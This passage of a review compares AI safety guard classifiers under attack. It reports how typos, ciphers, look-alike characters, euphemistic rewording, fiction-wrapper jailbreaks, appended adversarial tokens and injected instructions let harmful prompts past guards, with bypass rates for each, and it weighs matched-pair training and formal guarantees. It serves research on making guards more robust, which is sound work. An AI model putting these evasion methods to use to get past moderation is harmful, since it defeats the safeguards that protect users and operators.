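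Zhao and colleagues report only 81 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 61 for Llama Guard 3. The two studies may agree better than they appear to, because on a set with only harmful prompts, F1 scores of 90.6 and 76.9 correspond to recall of 83 and 62 percent. The lower figures could therefore be recall labeled as a different metric.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, mixing languages lowers some guards' scores much more than others'. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scores 77 on MultiJail, where each prompt is in one language, but 56 on CSRT, which mixes languages within a prompt. GPT-OSS-Safeguard falls from 80 to 63, while PolyGuard-Qwen rises from 78 to 81.

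A guard could score very high on CSRT without understanding mixed-language text, by treating the mixture itself as a sign of harm. Such a guard would also block ordinary bilingual users.

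## Fifteen guards tested on disguised and adversarial prompts

A guard can also score well on misspelled or encoded harmful prompts by flagging anything that looks strange. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) therefore disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. They tested 13 guards and a general Mistral model with two versions of its moderation instructions.

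The harmful prompts were 100 plainly dangerous requests from SimpleSafetyTests, a public set, and the controls were 100 harmless prompts. On undisguised prompts, each of the 15 guards missed between 0 and 28 percent of the harmful ones and flagged at most 3 percent of the harmless ones.

### Misspelled, encoded and veiled requests

Bassani and Sanchez used a program to pick out the keywords in each prompt, then misspelled or camouflaged only those words. For the ciphers, they encoded the text itself. They also rewrote the harmful requests by hand as "veiled expressions", with euphemisms and hints, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts flagged, then the share of harmless ones:

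| Disguise | Granite Guardian 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | MD-Judge | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 1% | 99% / 0% | 97% / 0% | 72% / 0% |
| Mixed typos | 99% / 11% | 92% / 0% | 75% / 0% | 60% / 0% |
| Spaces between letters | 100% / 1% | 97% / 0% | 66% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Vowels removed | 99% / 59% | 78% / 2% | 50% / 1% | 45% / 0% |
| Look-alike characters | 100% / 92% | 90% / 21% | 77% / 13% | 59% / 3% |
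| Letter-shift cipher | 96% / 95% | 26% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Morse code | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Numeric character codes | 100% / 100% | 29% / 48% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Veiled expressions | 93% / not tested | 68% / not tested | 61% / not tested | 51% / not tested |

The difference between the two numbers in a cell shows how well the guard still separates harmful from harmless text. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the difference falls from 99 points on undisguised text to 76 when the vowels are removed and −19 when the text is written in numeric codes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how chat models respond to encoded prompts, uses the same difference as its main measure.

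The cipher results mostly show that the guards could not decode the prompts. MD-Judge and ShieldGemma classified every prompt as safe, and Granite Guardian flagged everything or nothing, depending on the cipher. Llama Guard 3 is a partial exception, since it caught 26 percent of the harmful prompts in the letter-shift cipher with only 3 percent false positives. These results cannot be used to tell whether the guards depend on keywords, because the enciphered prompts contained no recognisable words.

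If a guard cannot read an encoding, the operator can decode the text before the guard checks it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a small guard caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts while they were encoded and all 100 after they were decoded. Decoding works only for encodings that the operator has anticipated.

Granite Guardian's results on camouflaged words show that it uses the disguise itself as a cue for harm. All four Granite models in the study flagged at least 92 percent of the harmless prompts written with look-alike characters. According to Bassani and Sanchez, Granite Guardian and MD-Judge were the only guards whose developers reported training on adversarial prompts. Granite Guardian may have learned the shortcut because most of the disguised text in that training data was harmful. But Granite Guardian 3 8B handled spaced-out letters almost perfectly, so it can read some camouflage.

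The results for typos and missing vowels are harder to interpret. Most guards outside the Granite family missed more harmful prompts and flagged few extra harmless ones. They may have depended on the damaged keywords, or they may no longer have been able to tell what the request was about, because the keywords carry much of its meaning. Damaging the same number of less important words would have provided a comparison.

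Putting spaces between letters, which leaves every letter in order, barely lowered the recall of Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B. Removing vowels, which destroys information, lowered it by 21 and 27 points. A rule that required a word's exact spelling would fail in both cases, so these guards seem to recover the word when they can, though they may still rely on it too heavily afterwards.

The results on veiled expressions are the best evidence that the guards depend on explicit wording. The prompts are in ordinary, correctly spelled English, yet the average miss rate across the 15 models rose from 7 to 30 percent. The evidence would be stronger if independent annotators had confirmed that the veiled requests were still clearly harmful. Bassani and Sanchez also included no veiled harmless prompts, so Granite Guardian may have caught 93 percent partly because it flags euphemisms in general.

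### Prompts designed as attacks

The same study used several published kinds of attack on chatbots, including one that places a request inside layers of fiction. With the original wording, Granite Guardian 3 8B caught every harmful request, but it also flagged 92 to 100 percent of harmless requests inside the same fiction, depending on the scene. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the fiction but kept its logic, the 8B guard missed 8 to 27 percent of the harmful requests. The 2B version went from missing none to missing 55 to 98 percent.

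This is close to a cue ablation, and it suggests that the Granite models had learned the published wording. That conclusion is less certain for ShieldGemma 9B. Its misses rose from at most 32 percent to at least 73 percent after the rewording, and Bassani and Sanchez suspect that it was also trained on the original. But it flagged none of the harmless requests in the original fiction, so it had not learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. The harmful request may have been harder to detect in the new wording.

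The study's most quoted figure, 44.5 percent, is the average miss rate under a different attack, in which an automated search added a single token (a word or fragment of a word) to each harmful prompt. The search chose the token to make the guard less likely to flag the prompt. The guards missed about 7 percent of the prompts without the token, so it accounts for roughly 37 percentage points. With four added tokens, every guard missed at least 81 percent.

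The result shows that irrelevant tokens can outweigh the request in a guard's decision, even for the Granite models, whose training data included examples of this kind of attack. The added tokens left the dangerous words intact, so the guards were not simply flagging every text that contained such a word.

### From public prompts to new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3 percent, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young reports a margin of error of about 8 points on the new prompts.

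Accuracy exaggerates some of these drops, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that passes nearly everything therefore looks much better on the public set. Young's overall figures for harmful prompts make it possible to estimate recall on each set. The estimates are ranges because they depend on how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each guard passed:

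| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's recall is about the same on both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of prompts. The three guards with the best public results have a gap that the mix doesn't explain, and Qwen3Guard's is still more than 50 points.

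Some of the new prompts also have doubtful labels. Young's examples of attacks include a customer who asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, and someone who asks how a company detects gradual wear in its machinery. A guard trained to detect crime, hate and self-harm has little reason to flag either. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they could have been using a definition of harm that no guard uses. Part of Qwen3Guard's low score may therefore come from reasonable verdicts.

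Young suggests benchmark contamination as another possible cause, meaning that test prompts or close copies of them were in the guards' training data. A large model can memorise the label of a particular text without learning a rule about any word in it. If a guard has memorised a share c of the harmful test prompts and catches a share r of the others, its measured recall is

c + (1 − c) · r.

With r at 33 percent, a measured recall of 90 percent requires c to be about 85 percent, so contamination would have to be very extensive to explain the whole gap by itself. It could be that extensive, because most of the public harmful prompts are jailbreaks that circulated online in 2022 and 2023, and many reuse the same templates. Training data can also overlap with a benchmark without the developer hiding it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a later comparison of 15 guards, marks two of the scores for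 NVIDIA's Nemotron guard with a warning about evaluation leakage.

Memorisation can look like keyword dependence in an ablation test, because changing a word may stop the guard from recognising a prompt it has memorised. But changing almost any word could have this effect, whereas a keyword shortcut depends on particular words. New prompts on the same topics and in the same style as the public ones would also help test for memorisation. A guard that had memorised the public prompts should do worse on the new ones too, while a guard that only has trouble with Young's more indirect style should do well on them. Young did not run such a test and says that the gap cannot prove contamination.

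### What jailbreak transfer can show

Jailbreak transfer is the extent to which prompts built to defeat one model also work on another model or guard. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that an automated system built against a 70-billion-parameter model and that also worked on a 125-million-parameter model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models in 380 pairings. Jailbreaks transferred more often between models with similar internal representations of ordinary prompts, and stronger jailbreaks transferred better.

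Many guards are fine-tuned versions of the same few language models, so they may share weaknesses. The 84 jailbreak templates that Bassani and Sanchez took from public collections offer a partial test of this, because users wrote them to defeat chatbots rather than guards. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10 percent of the harmful requests in these templates, up from 1 percent without them, and flagged 8 percent of the harmless requests. Most of the templates therefore did not work well against it.

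Yet each of the 100 harmful requests got past Llama Guard 3 8B in at least one template, and the same was true of eight other models. With this many attempts, a success is likely even if most attempts fail. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 84 fail is about 1 in 7,000. MD-Judge caught every harmful request in every template, but it also flagged 89 percent of the harmless requests. Some of those flags may be justified, because a template that tells a chatbot to abandon its rules can violate a policy even when the request inside it is harmless.

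A disguised prompt may pass many guards because they share a weakness, or because the disguise has removed the harmful meaning or obscured it so well that a careful human reader would miss it. As with translations, researchers can check by having people who have not seen the originals label the prompts, and by testing whether a capable chat model still gives harmful answers to them. Bassani and Sanchez did neither check, and they caution that a prompt that gets past a guard will not necessarily produce a harmful answer from the model behind it.

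*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how lost meaning can distort a comparison between judges. The study used a language model to translate harmful requests into Chinese and measured how often each judge stopped flagging them. Jev, a commercial model that answers preset questions with probabilities, passed 8 percent of the requests it had flagged in English, while general language models passed 23 to 38 percent. This gap was false because the translator had refused to translate 43 percent of the requests. With complete translations, all the judges passed between 8 and 14 percent.

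### The same attack on several guards

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked five guards using only prompts that all five had first caught, to rule out prompts that were unclear from the start. The benchmark, which is unrelated to the multilingual guard PolyGuard, has more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 safety policies, from the rules of social networks to the EU's AI Act. For each rule, language models wrote an example that breaks it, then changed the example slightly to make it harmless.

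Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to harmful examples that all five guards had flagged. These are the average shares that each guard then passed:

| Guard | Passed after the attack |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a guard | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

The original request stayed in the prompt, and every guard had recognised it as harmful. The guards are therefore unlikely to have failed because the request lost its meaning or was too hard to classify in the first place. They may not share a single weakness, since their failure rates differ widely. The rates are also fully comparable only if the attack text suited each guard equally well, and it may not have, because Kang and colleagues refined it using feedback from guards.

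WildGuard's training data include both harmful and harmless disguised prompts, which may have helped. It might also flag the attack text itself. Testing it on harmless prompts with the same text would have shown whether it does. On finance, it passed only 3.6 percent of the attacked examples. A tendency to flag everything does not explain this result, because WildGuard's F1 and recall on finance imply that it flagged only about 1 percent of ordinary harmless examples, assuming that half of the examples were harmless.

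Some of the added text is addressed to the guard and meant to give it a new task or new rules. Most guards start from models trained to follow instructions, so a guard can interpret a harmful request correctly, without relying on keywords, and still fail because it follows the text added after the request. Young observed a related failure in two guards, which answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6 and 11.1 percent of their outputs.

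Li and colleagues compared a wider range of systems under identical attacks: Jev, five general language models and two dedicated classifiers. When they sent the same moderation prompts a second time, GPT-6 Astra changed 7.5 percent of its verdicts and Jev changed 1.0 percent.

The strongest attack on the general models added a sentence asking only for a broad explanation of why somemight do what the request described. GPT-6 Astra then let through 56 percent of the requests it had previously flagged, compared with 9 percent for Jev. But the added sentence may have changed the correct verdict, since explaining motives can be harmless even when giving instructions would not be. Jev may only have reacted to the harmful request quoted in the prompt. It also wrongly flagged 27 percent of unaltered harmless requests, the highest rate, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the general models.

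The results for phishing emails are easier to interpret. Li and colleagues added a sentence to each email claiming an innocent purpose for it and changed nothing else. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62 percent of the phishing emails it had caught before. Its verdict never changed when it received the same email twice, so random variation is unlikely to explain the misses. Jev missed none of the emails it had caught before, and the general models missed between 0 and 28 percent of theirs, so the emails were still recognisable as phishing.

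The same sentence had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2 in a test with injected instructions, raising the share it flagged from 66 to 100 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on injections treats any comment about the input as a sign of attack. The two classifiers had different tasks, but a learned response to the sentence explains the opposite effects better than a general failure to understand the text. Llama Guard 3 had caught only 52 of the 100 emails without the sentence, so its result reflects only about 32 changed verdicts.

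### What a formal guarantee covers

All of these studies, like the human attack testing of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, can find failures but cannot show that no others exist. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each turns a text into a long list of numbers, x, and its last layer converts that list into a score:

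f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The weights w and the constant b are fixed after training, and the sigmoid curve σ always rises. To define a harmful region, Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u in each dimension. The lowest score in the box comes from

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, a two-dimensional classifier might have weights of 2 and −1, b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. If x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1.5, the lowest-scoring point is (1, 1.5). There z is 0.5 and the score is 0.62, so the guarantee holds. If x₂ can reach 3, the lowest score is 0.27 and the guarantee fails.

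Every single box and every set of smaller boxes around clusters of texts failed for all three classifiers. The single-box failures add little to an ordinary test, because some of the 10,000 toxic texts already scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, and a box that encloses a missed text cannot pass. Even without such texts, the worst corner of a box combines the least favourable value in every dimension, which may not correspond to any real sentence.

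Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the same points and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. They did this at the threshold with the best balance of errors and at one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a separate test:

| Classifier | Toxic test texts caught, balanced threshold | Distribution covered, balanced threshold | Distribution covered, low threshold | Harmless test texts flagged, low threshold |
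|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. The classifier caught every toxic test text, but the calculation covers only 80 percent of its distribution. GPT-2 has higher coverage even though it caught fewer texts. The coverage figures apply to the fitted curves, which may fit the real texts poorly. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to use a simpler curve that ignores how the dimensions vary together. BERT has full coverage at the low threshold, but it also flags 59 of the 100 harmless test texts.

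A region of these internal numbers contains infinitely many points, most of which don't correspond to any text, and there is no method for turning a given point back into a prompt. A region can also leave out harmful texts and include harmless ones. The single box for Llama contained only 23 percent of new toxic texts, so a successful guarantee would not have covered the other 77 percent. The box for GPT-2 contained at least 44 percent of the harmless test texts, so a guarantee that the classifier flags everything in the box would have meant wrongly flagging those texts too.

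The guarantee also covers only the last layer. A typo, a euphemism or an added token changes the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce, and the calculation doesn't limit the size of that change. A disguised request can therefore fall outside a certified region even if the original was well inside it.

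## HaloGuard: training on matched harmful and harmless prompts

A guard that has learned to flag the word "threat" needs harmless training examples that contain it. WildGuard's training data include about 6,000 plainly worded prompts of this kind. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, July 2026) describes the fullest published attempt to supply such examples for every type of harm. The report covers two guards from the company Astroware AI, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, which classify users' prompts. Both started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models.

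### From a list of harms to a pair of prompts

Sangameswaran and colleagues first wrote 46 policies and divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Twenty-nine policies cover harms such as violence and fraud, and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as cooking and programming. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests, and the legitimate requests that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and one of the legitimate requests is for help analysing a fire investigator's report.

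A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin. The twin keeps the topic and, where possible, the sensitive words, but changes the purpose to one of nine fixed options, such as law, history, statistics, journalism, forensics and the origin of words. Each twin's specification lists four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, and forbids operational detail so that the twin cannot turn into a request for dangerous instructions. A search-based check found errors in about 3 percent of these references during development, and the team corrected them.

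An invented pair about threats might look like this:

| Label | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Write a letter threatening my neighbour so that he moves out. |
| Harmless | Does 18 U.S.C. § 876, the US law on threats sent by mail, apply to a letter threatening a neighbour? |

Both prompts contain the words "letter", "threatening" and "neighbour", so a classifier can't use any of those words to tell the prompts apart. It could use the word "bomb" to distinguish the prompts in the Qwen team's pair about a bomb and a cake.

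The team put both prompts in a pair, with all their translations and disguised copies, in either the training set or the test set. If a guard trained on the harmful prompt and was tested on the harmless one, its classification would partly measure whether it recognised the topic.

### Counting a word before and after pairing

Suppose "threat" appears in 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and a developer adds one harmless twin for each harmful prompt:

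| Training data | Harmful prompts with "threat" | Harmless prompts with "threat" | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pairing | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| After pairing, every twin keeps the word | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| After pairing, a third of the twins keep the word | 900 | 400 | 69% |

About 45 percent of HaloGuard's English prompts are harmful, so a word with a harmful share of 47 percent barely helps predict the label, and a guard gains little by learning it. The last row shows why the twins have to keep the sensitive words. If most twins replace "threat" with a synonym, the word still predicts the harmful label, so a guard can use it as a shortcut.

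Sangameswaran and colleagues apply the phrase "exhaustive and one-to-one" to their pairing of subcategories, not individual prompts. Their source data contain 155,769 harmless twins. If each had a separate partner, there would be 311,538 paired prompts, but only 231,231 prompts have a label linking them to a partner. The paper doesn't report how often the twins kept the sensitive words, so it's unclear how much the pairing changed the counts for real words.

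### What can still give the harmless prompt away

Pairing can replace one shortcut with another. If 100 of the 900 twins have a legal purpose and contain the word "statute", the training data gains 100 harmless uses of that word and no harmful ones. A guard could then learn that legal vocabulary, or a scholarly tone in general, means a prompt is safe. An attacker could exploit this by citing a statute before asking for the threatening letter.

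To counter this, the team had the language model imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of a real user's prompt when writing both halves of a pair. The team also added wrappers to some prompts, such as a role-play, a research pretext, a claim of authority or an encoding, and used the same wrappers for harmful and harmless prompts. The research pretexts matter most here, because they give some harmful prompts a scholarly tone too.

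These steps should help, but Sangameswaran and colleagues don't report how often each tone or wrapper occurs under each label. They also don't report whether a simple classifier can tell the matched harmful and harmless prompts apart by style. A word-count model like the one Shire and Kim trained on prompt injections would be an easy way to check.

For an early version of HaloGuard, the team translated only the harmful prompts, so language became a cue for harm. The classifier rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly harmful. The team then translated the matching harmless prompts as well.

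### Results against other guards

The finished collection has 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35 percent are harmful. Another 48 percent are harmless prompts close to a harmful subject, including the twins of harmful prompts. The remaining 17 percent are ordinary harmless requests, included to keep the guard from flagging everyday text just because it is unusual. Training took 8 hours on two GPUs for the smaller model and 31 hours for the larger one.

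These are F1 scores on four of the seven English test sets, with the average over all seven:

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | 83.7 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4B | 87.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 74.1 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.8 | 91.4 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
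| WildGuard 7B | 72.1 | 89.4 | 70.8 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.9 |

HaloGuard's average is impressive for its size, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The comparison uses Qwen3Guard's strict mode, although its loose mode scores almost as high on ToxicChat as the smaller HaloGuard. HaloGuard's training data also include or imitate prompts from the training portions of Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and WildGuard. The test prompts are different, but they have the same style and are labelled by the same rules. Some of the other classifiers had a similar advantage. For example, WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix.

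The smaller HaloGuard has a recall of 90.5 percent (9.5 percent misses) and a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent. Sangameswaran and colleagues give two conflicting sets of figures for the larger one, 7.7 percent misses with 4.7 percent false positives and 9.6 percent misses with 3.5 percent false positives, so it is unclear whether the extra parameters mainly reduced misses or false positives. They report only F1 for the other guards, so readers cannot tell whether HaloGuard blocks fewer harmless prompts than the other guards at the same recall.

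The false-positive rate was much higher on another test set, PolyGuardPrompts. The smaller HaloGuard missed only 0.3 percent of the harmful English prompts but flagged 22.1 percent of the harmless ones, and it flagged 68.5 percent of the harmless prompts in Hindi. Much of PolyGuardPrompts comes from WildGuardMix, which is also the source of WildGuardTest, where HaloGuard did very well. A lower threshold could produce this pattern, but the report does not say whether the thresholds differed.

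### What nobody has tested

Sangameswaran and colleagues did not train a version of HaloGuard without the matched pairs. HaloGuard also differs from its rivals in its base model, the amount and variety of its data, its wrappers and its ordinary harmless prompts, and any of these could explain its higher scores. The results show that the whole recipe works well on these test sets, but not that the pairs caused the improvement.

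The HaloGuard paper also does not measure keyword dependence directly, for instance by replacing sensitive words in harmless prompts and counting how often the verdict changes. XSTest, the usual public test for wrongly flagging harmless prompts that contain sensitive words, would not be a fair test of HaloGuard because the classifier's training data include about 21,000 records based on it.

A direct test would replace the twins with the same number of unrelated harmless prompts, retrain the guard, and compare both versions on matched pairs written by someone else. Dixon and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared passages containing identity words with randomly chosen ones. In StepGuard's experiments on agent actions, including harmless runs with the same tools raised F1 even when the number of training examples stayed fixed. *SafetyPairs* (2025) reports that adding minimally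 changed safe versions of unsafe images improved small image classifiers trained on few examples. These two results make it plausible that HaloGuard's pairs help, but neither concerns prompts.

### Correcting the test labels

Sangameswaran and colleagues argue that many of HaloGuard's apparent misses are labeling errors in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 disagreements between the guard and the benchmark labels, and judged the label wrong in 731 of them. After they corrected those labels, the smaller guard's miss rate fell from 9.5 to 3.1 percent and its F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3. They call these the "de-noised" results.

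Some of the corrections are convincing. For example, one benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The review also upheld 97 percent of the guard's false positives as real mistakes by the guard. But each correction was based on HaloGuard's own policies, which also determined its training data. Where a benchmark defines harm more broadly than those policies do, this procedure counts the difference as the benchmark's error.

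The review also covered only cases where the guard and the label disagreed. Suppose a guard agrees with the label on 900 of 1,000 prompts, and reviewers find that the label was wrong in 50 of the 100 disagreements. The guard's accuracy then appears to rise from 90 to 95 percent. If 50 of the 900 agreed labels are also wrong, the guard made 50 errors that the review missed, and its true accuracy is still 90 percent.

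Reviewing only the disagreements can therefore raise a score but never lower it. Sangameswaran and colleagues call the corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they left some disagreements unreviewed, but this ignores cases where the guard and the labels are both wrong. The other guards' scores still use the original labels, so the corrected 95.3 cannot be compared with PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0.

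### HaloGuard 2.0 and the prompt as a shortcut

HaloGuard 2.0 scores a chatbot's response word by word as the chatbot writes it. Lenin and colleagues first trained the English version on 478,532 responses. Of the harmful responses, 97.8 percent were harmful from the first word, so the classifier could often label a response correctly from the prompt alone.

To test for this shortcut, they made 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guard classified both responses correctly in only 13.9 percent of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent, and never flagged only the safe one. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

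The team then wrote 106,043 responses to correct the guard's errors. Every safe response is paired with a harmful response to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful responses begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. Earlier attempts had shown that the harmful counterparts were needed. When the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful counterparts, the false-positive rate halved but recall fell by 17 points. The safe responses that Feng and colleagues describe in Aegis2 also had no harmful counterparts.

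In an early version of HaloGuard, different language models wrote the safe and harmful responses in each pair. The guard's score on the paired test rose from 13.9 to 88 percent, but its average F1 on public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each response, so they then had the same model write both halves of every pair.

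Retraining on the corrective responses was not enough by itself. In an earlier round, fine-tuning the first guard on them lowered average F1 from 72.8 to 69.1, and training a new guard on all the data together gave 70.7. Averaging the parameters of the original and corrected guards worked much better. These are the results for the released guard, which is such an average:

| Test set | F1 | False-positive rate | Misses |
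|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest responses | 68.0 → 85.4 | 14.1% → 5.4% | 14.1% → 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 58.9 → 71.9 | 14.1% → 4.9% | 28.7% → 30.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 → 83.5 | 27.7% → 27.0% | 23.9% → 7.9% |
| All six test sets | 72.8 → 83.6 | 23.0% → 14.3% | 30.2% → 19.5% |

The averaging undoes part of the correction. In an earlier round, an equal average detected 47.6 percent of the responses that turned harmful midway, compared with 72.6 percent for the corrected guard alone. Lenin and colleagues don't report the released guard's results on the paired test that revealed the shortcut.

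### Learning from the test's own errors

The gain of almost 11 points in average F1 is hard to interpret because the errors that guided the corrective responses came partly from the same six test sets. Lenin and colleagues excluded exact copies and near-duplicates of the test items, which prevents the guard from memorising the answers. But the guard could still learn which subjects, phrasings and labelling habits led to its errors on those tests.

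The HaloGuard paper also reports a "held-out" F1 score of 83.3, measured on half of each test set with thresholds chosen on the other half. This split checks only whether the thresholds fit the test sets too closely, because errors from both halves had already shaped the corrective data.

A fair test would generate corrections from five of the test sets and measure the gain on the sixth. Without such a test, the comparison with other guards is unreliable. HaloGuard 2.0 averages 83.63 and the two larger Qwen3Guard models average 83.57, so even slight overfitting to the test sets could explain the lead.

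### Disguised prompts reduce a different error

Matched pairs should lower a guard's false-positive rate, because harmless examples, such as a question about threatening letters, train it not to flag a prompt just because it contains a certain word. Adversarial augmentation should reduce misses, because harmful requests hidden in a story or an encoding train it not to rely on the usual warning words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a report on Anthropic's guards, found that training on more kinds of disguise generally increased recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

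If only the harmful prompts are disguised, however, the disguise itself becomes a cue. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, tested this with a guard based on Qwen3Guard. An automated attacker disguised both harmful and harmless training prompts, and the team then removed parts of the harmless data. These are the shares of harmless test prompts that each version flagged:

| Training data | Everyday questions | Harmless requests on sensitive topics |
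|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Only the harmful prompts disguised | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 41.8% | 75.0% |

Recall on harmful prompts rose in the two reduced versions, but Qi and colleagues suggest that these guards had simply become stricter. The harmless disguised prompts made a large difference even on undisguised everyday questions.

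Indirect wording can disguise a harmful request even without an encoding or a story. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect, and language models and people both confirmed that the aim stayed the same. With its threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 99 percent of the blunt versions and 40 percent of the indirect ones.

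Karne also changed the guard's internal activations for indirect requests without changing their text. Among requests that the chatbot behind the guard would have answered, adding the average activation difference between blunt and indirect requests raised the share flagged from 26 to 100 percent. The same difference calculated from harmless requests worked nearly as well. This is strong evidence that bluntness itself affects the verdict, since harmless requests contain no harm that could account for the difference.

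Karne then fine-tuned the guard and measured its recall on harmful requests that the chatbot would answer:

| Training data | Recall |
|---|---|
| Original guard | 24% |
| Added data without the rewordings | 42% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% |

The guard that reached 98 percent also flagged more harmless text. Training on harmless requests in all three wordings removed the false positives on indirect phrasing. But adding harmless prompts with alarming words, taken from OR-Bench, undid all of the improvement on outside benchmarks. Karne concludes that these prompts taught the guard to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety.

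This result is relevant to HaloGuard, whose harmless twins also combine alarming words with less direct requests. The DARWIN guard's harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench too, but the attacker had disguised them in the same ways as the harmful ones. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that harmless examples need to match the harmful ones in phrasing as well as vocabulary.

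Even with balanced data, a guard that misses fewer harmful prompts may flag more harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a small Russian and English guard trained on harmful and harmless text with matched topics, such as drugs and pharmacology, and the same eight disguises. On plain Russian requests, it missed 5 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones. On disguised requests, both rates were 13 percent. Over six rounds of changes to the data, the team repeatedly found that catching more disguised harmful text meant blocking more disguised harmless text, or the reverse. With only 0.6 billion parameters, the guard may be too small to read some of the disguises reliably.

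A detector can learn a new shortcut even as its overall score improves. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on prompt injections placed in ordinary documents. Over three passes through the data, the detector's recall on attacks inside Wikipedia text rose from about 30 to almost 80 percent, but its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0 to 47 percent. The false-positive rate for every other document source stayed at or below 3 percent. Overall F1 was 0.934 after the first pass and 0.941 after the third, so a developer who chose the version with the best F1 would have chosen the one with the shortcut.

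HaloGuard's developers also collect new attacks through a weekly public contest and retrain the guards on the successful ones, but they have not yet published a measurement of how much this helps. Attackers can poison automated augmentation of this general kind. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampering with a small share of the attack examples can teach a guard new shortcuts.

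## Constitutional Classifiers: judging the whole exchange and combining different signals

HaloGuard's developers wrote their policies first and had a language model generate training prompts from them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built guards in a similar way in 2025 and replaced them with a cheaper design in January 2026. Both designs are better documented than most guards that screen real traffic at a large company.

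### A written constitution and two separate filters

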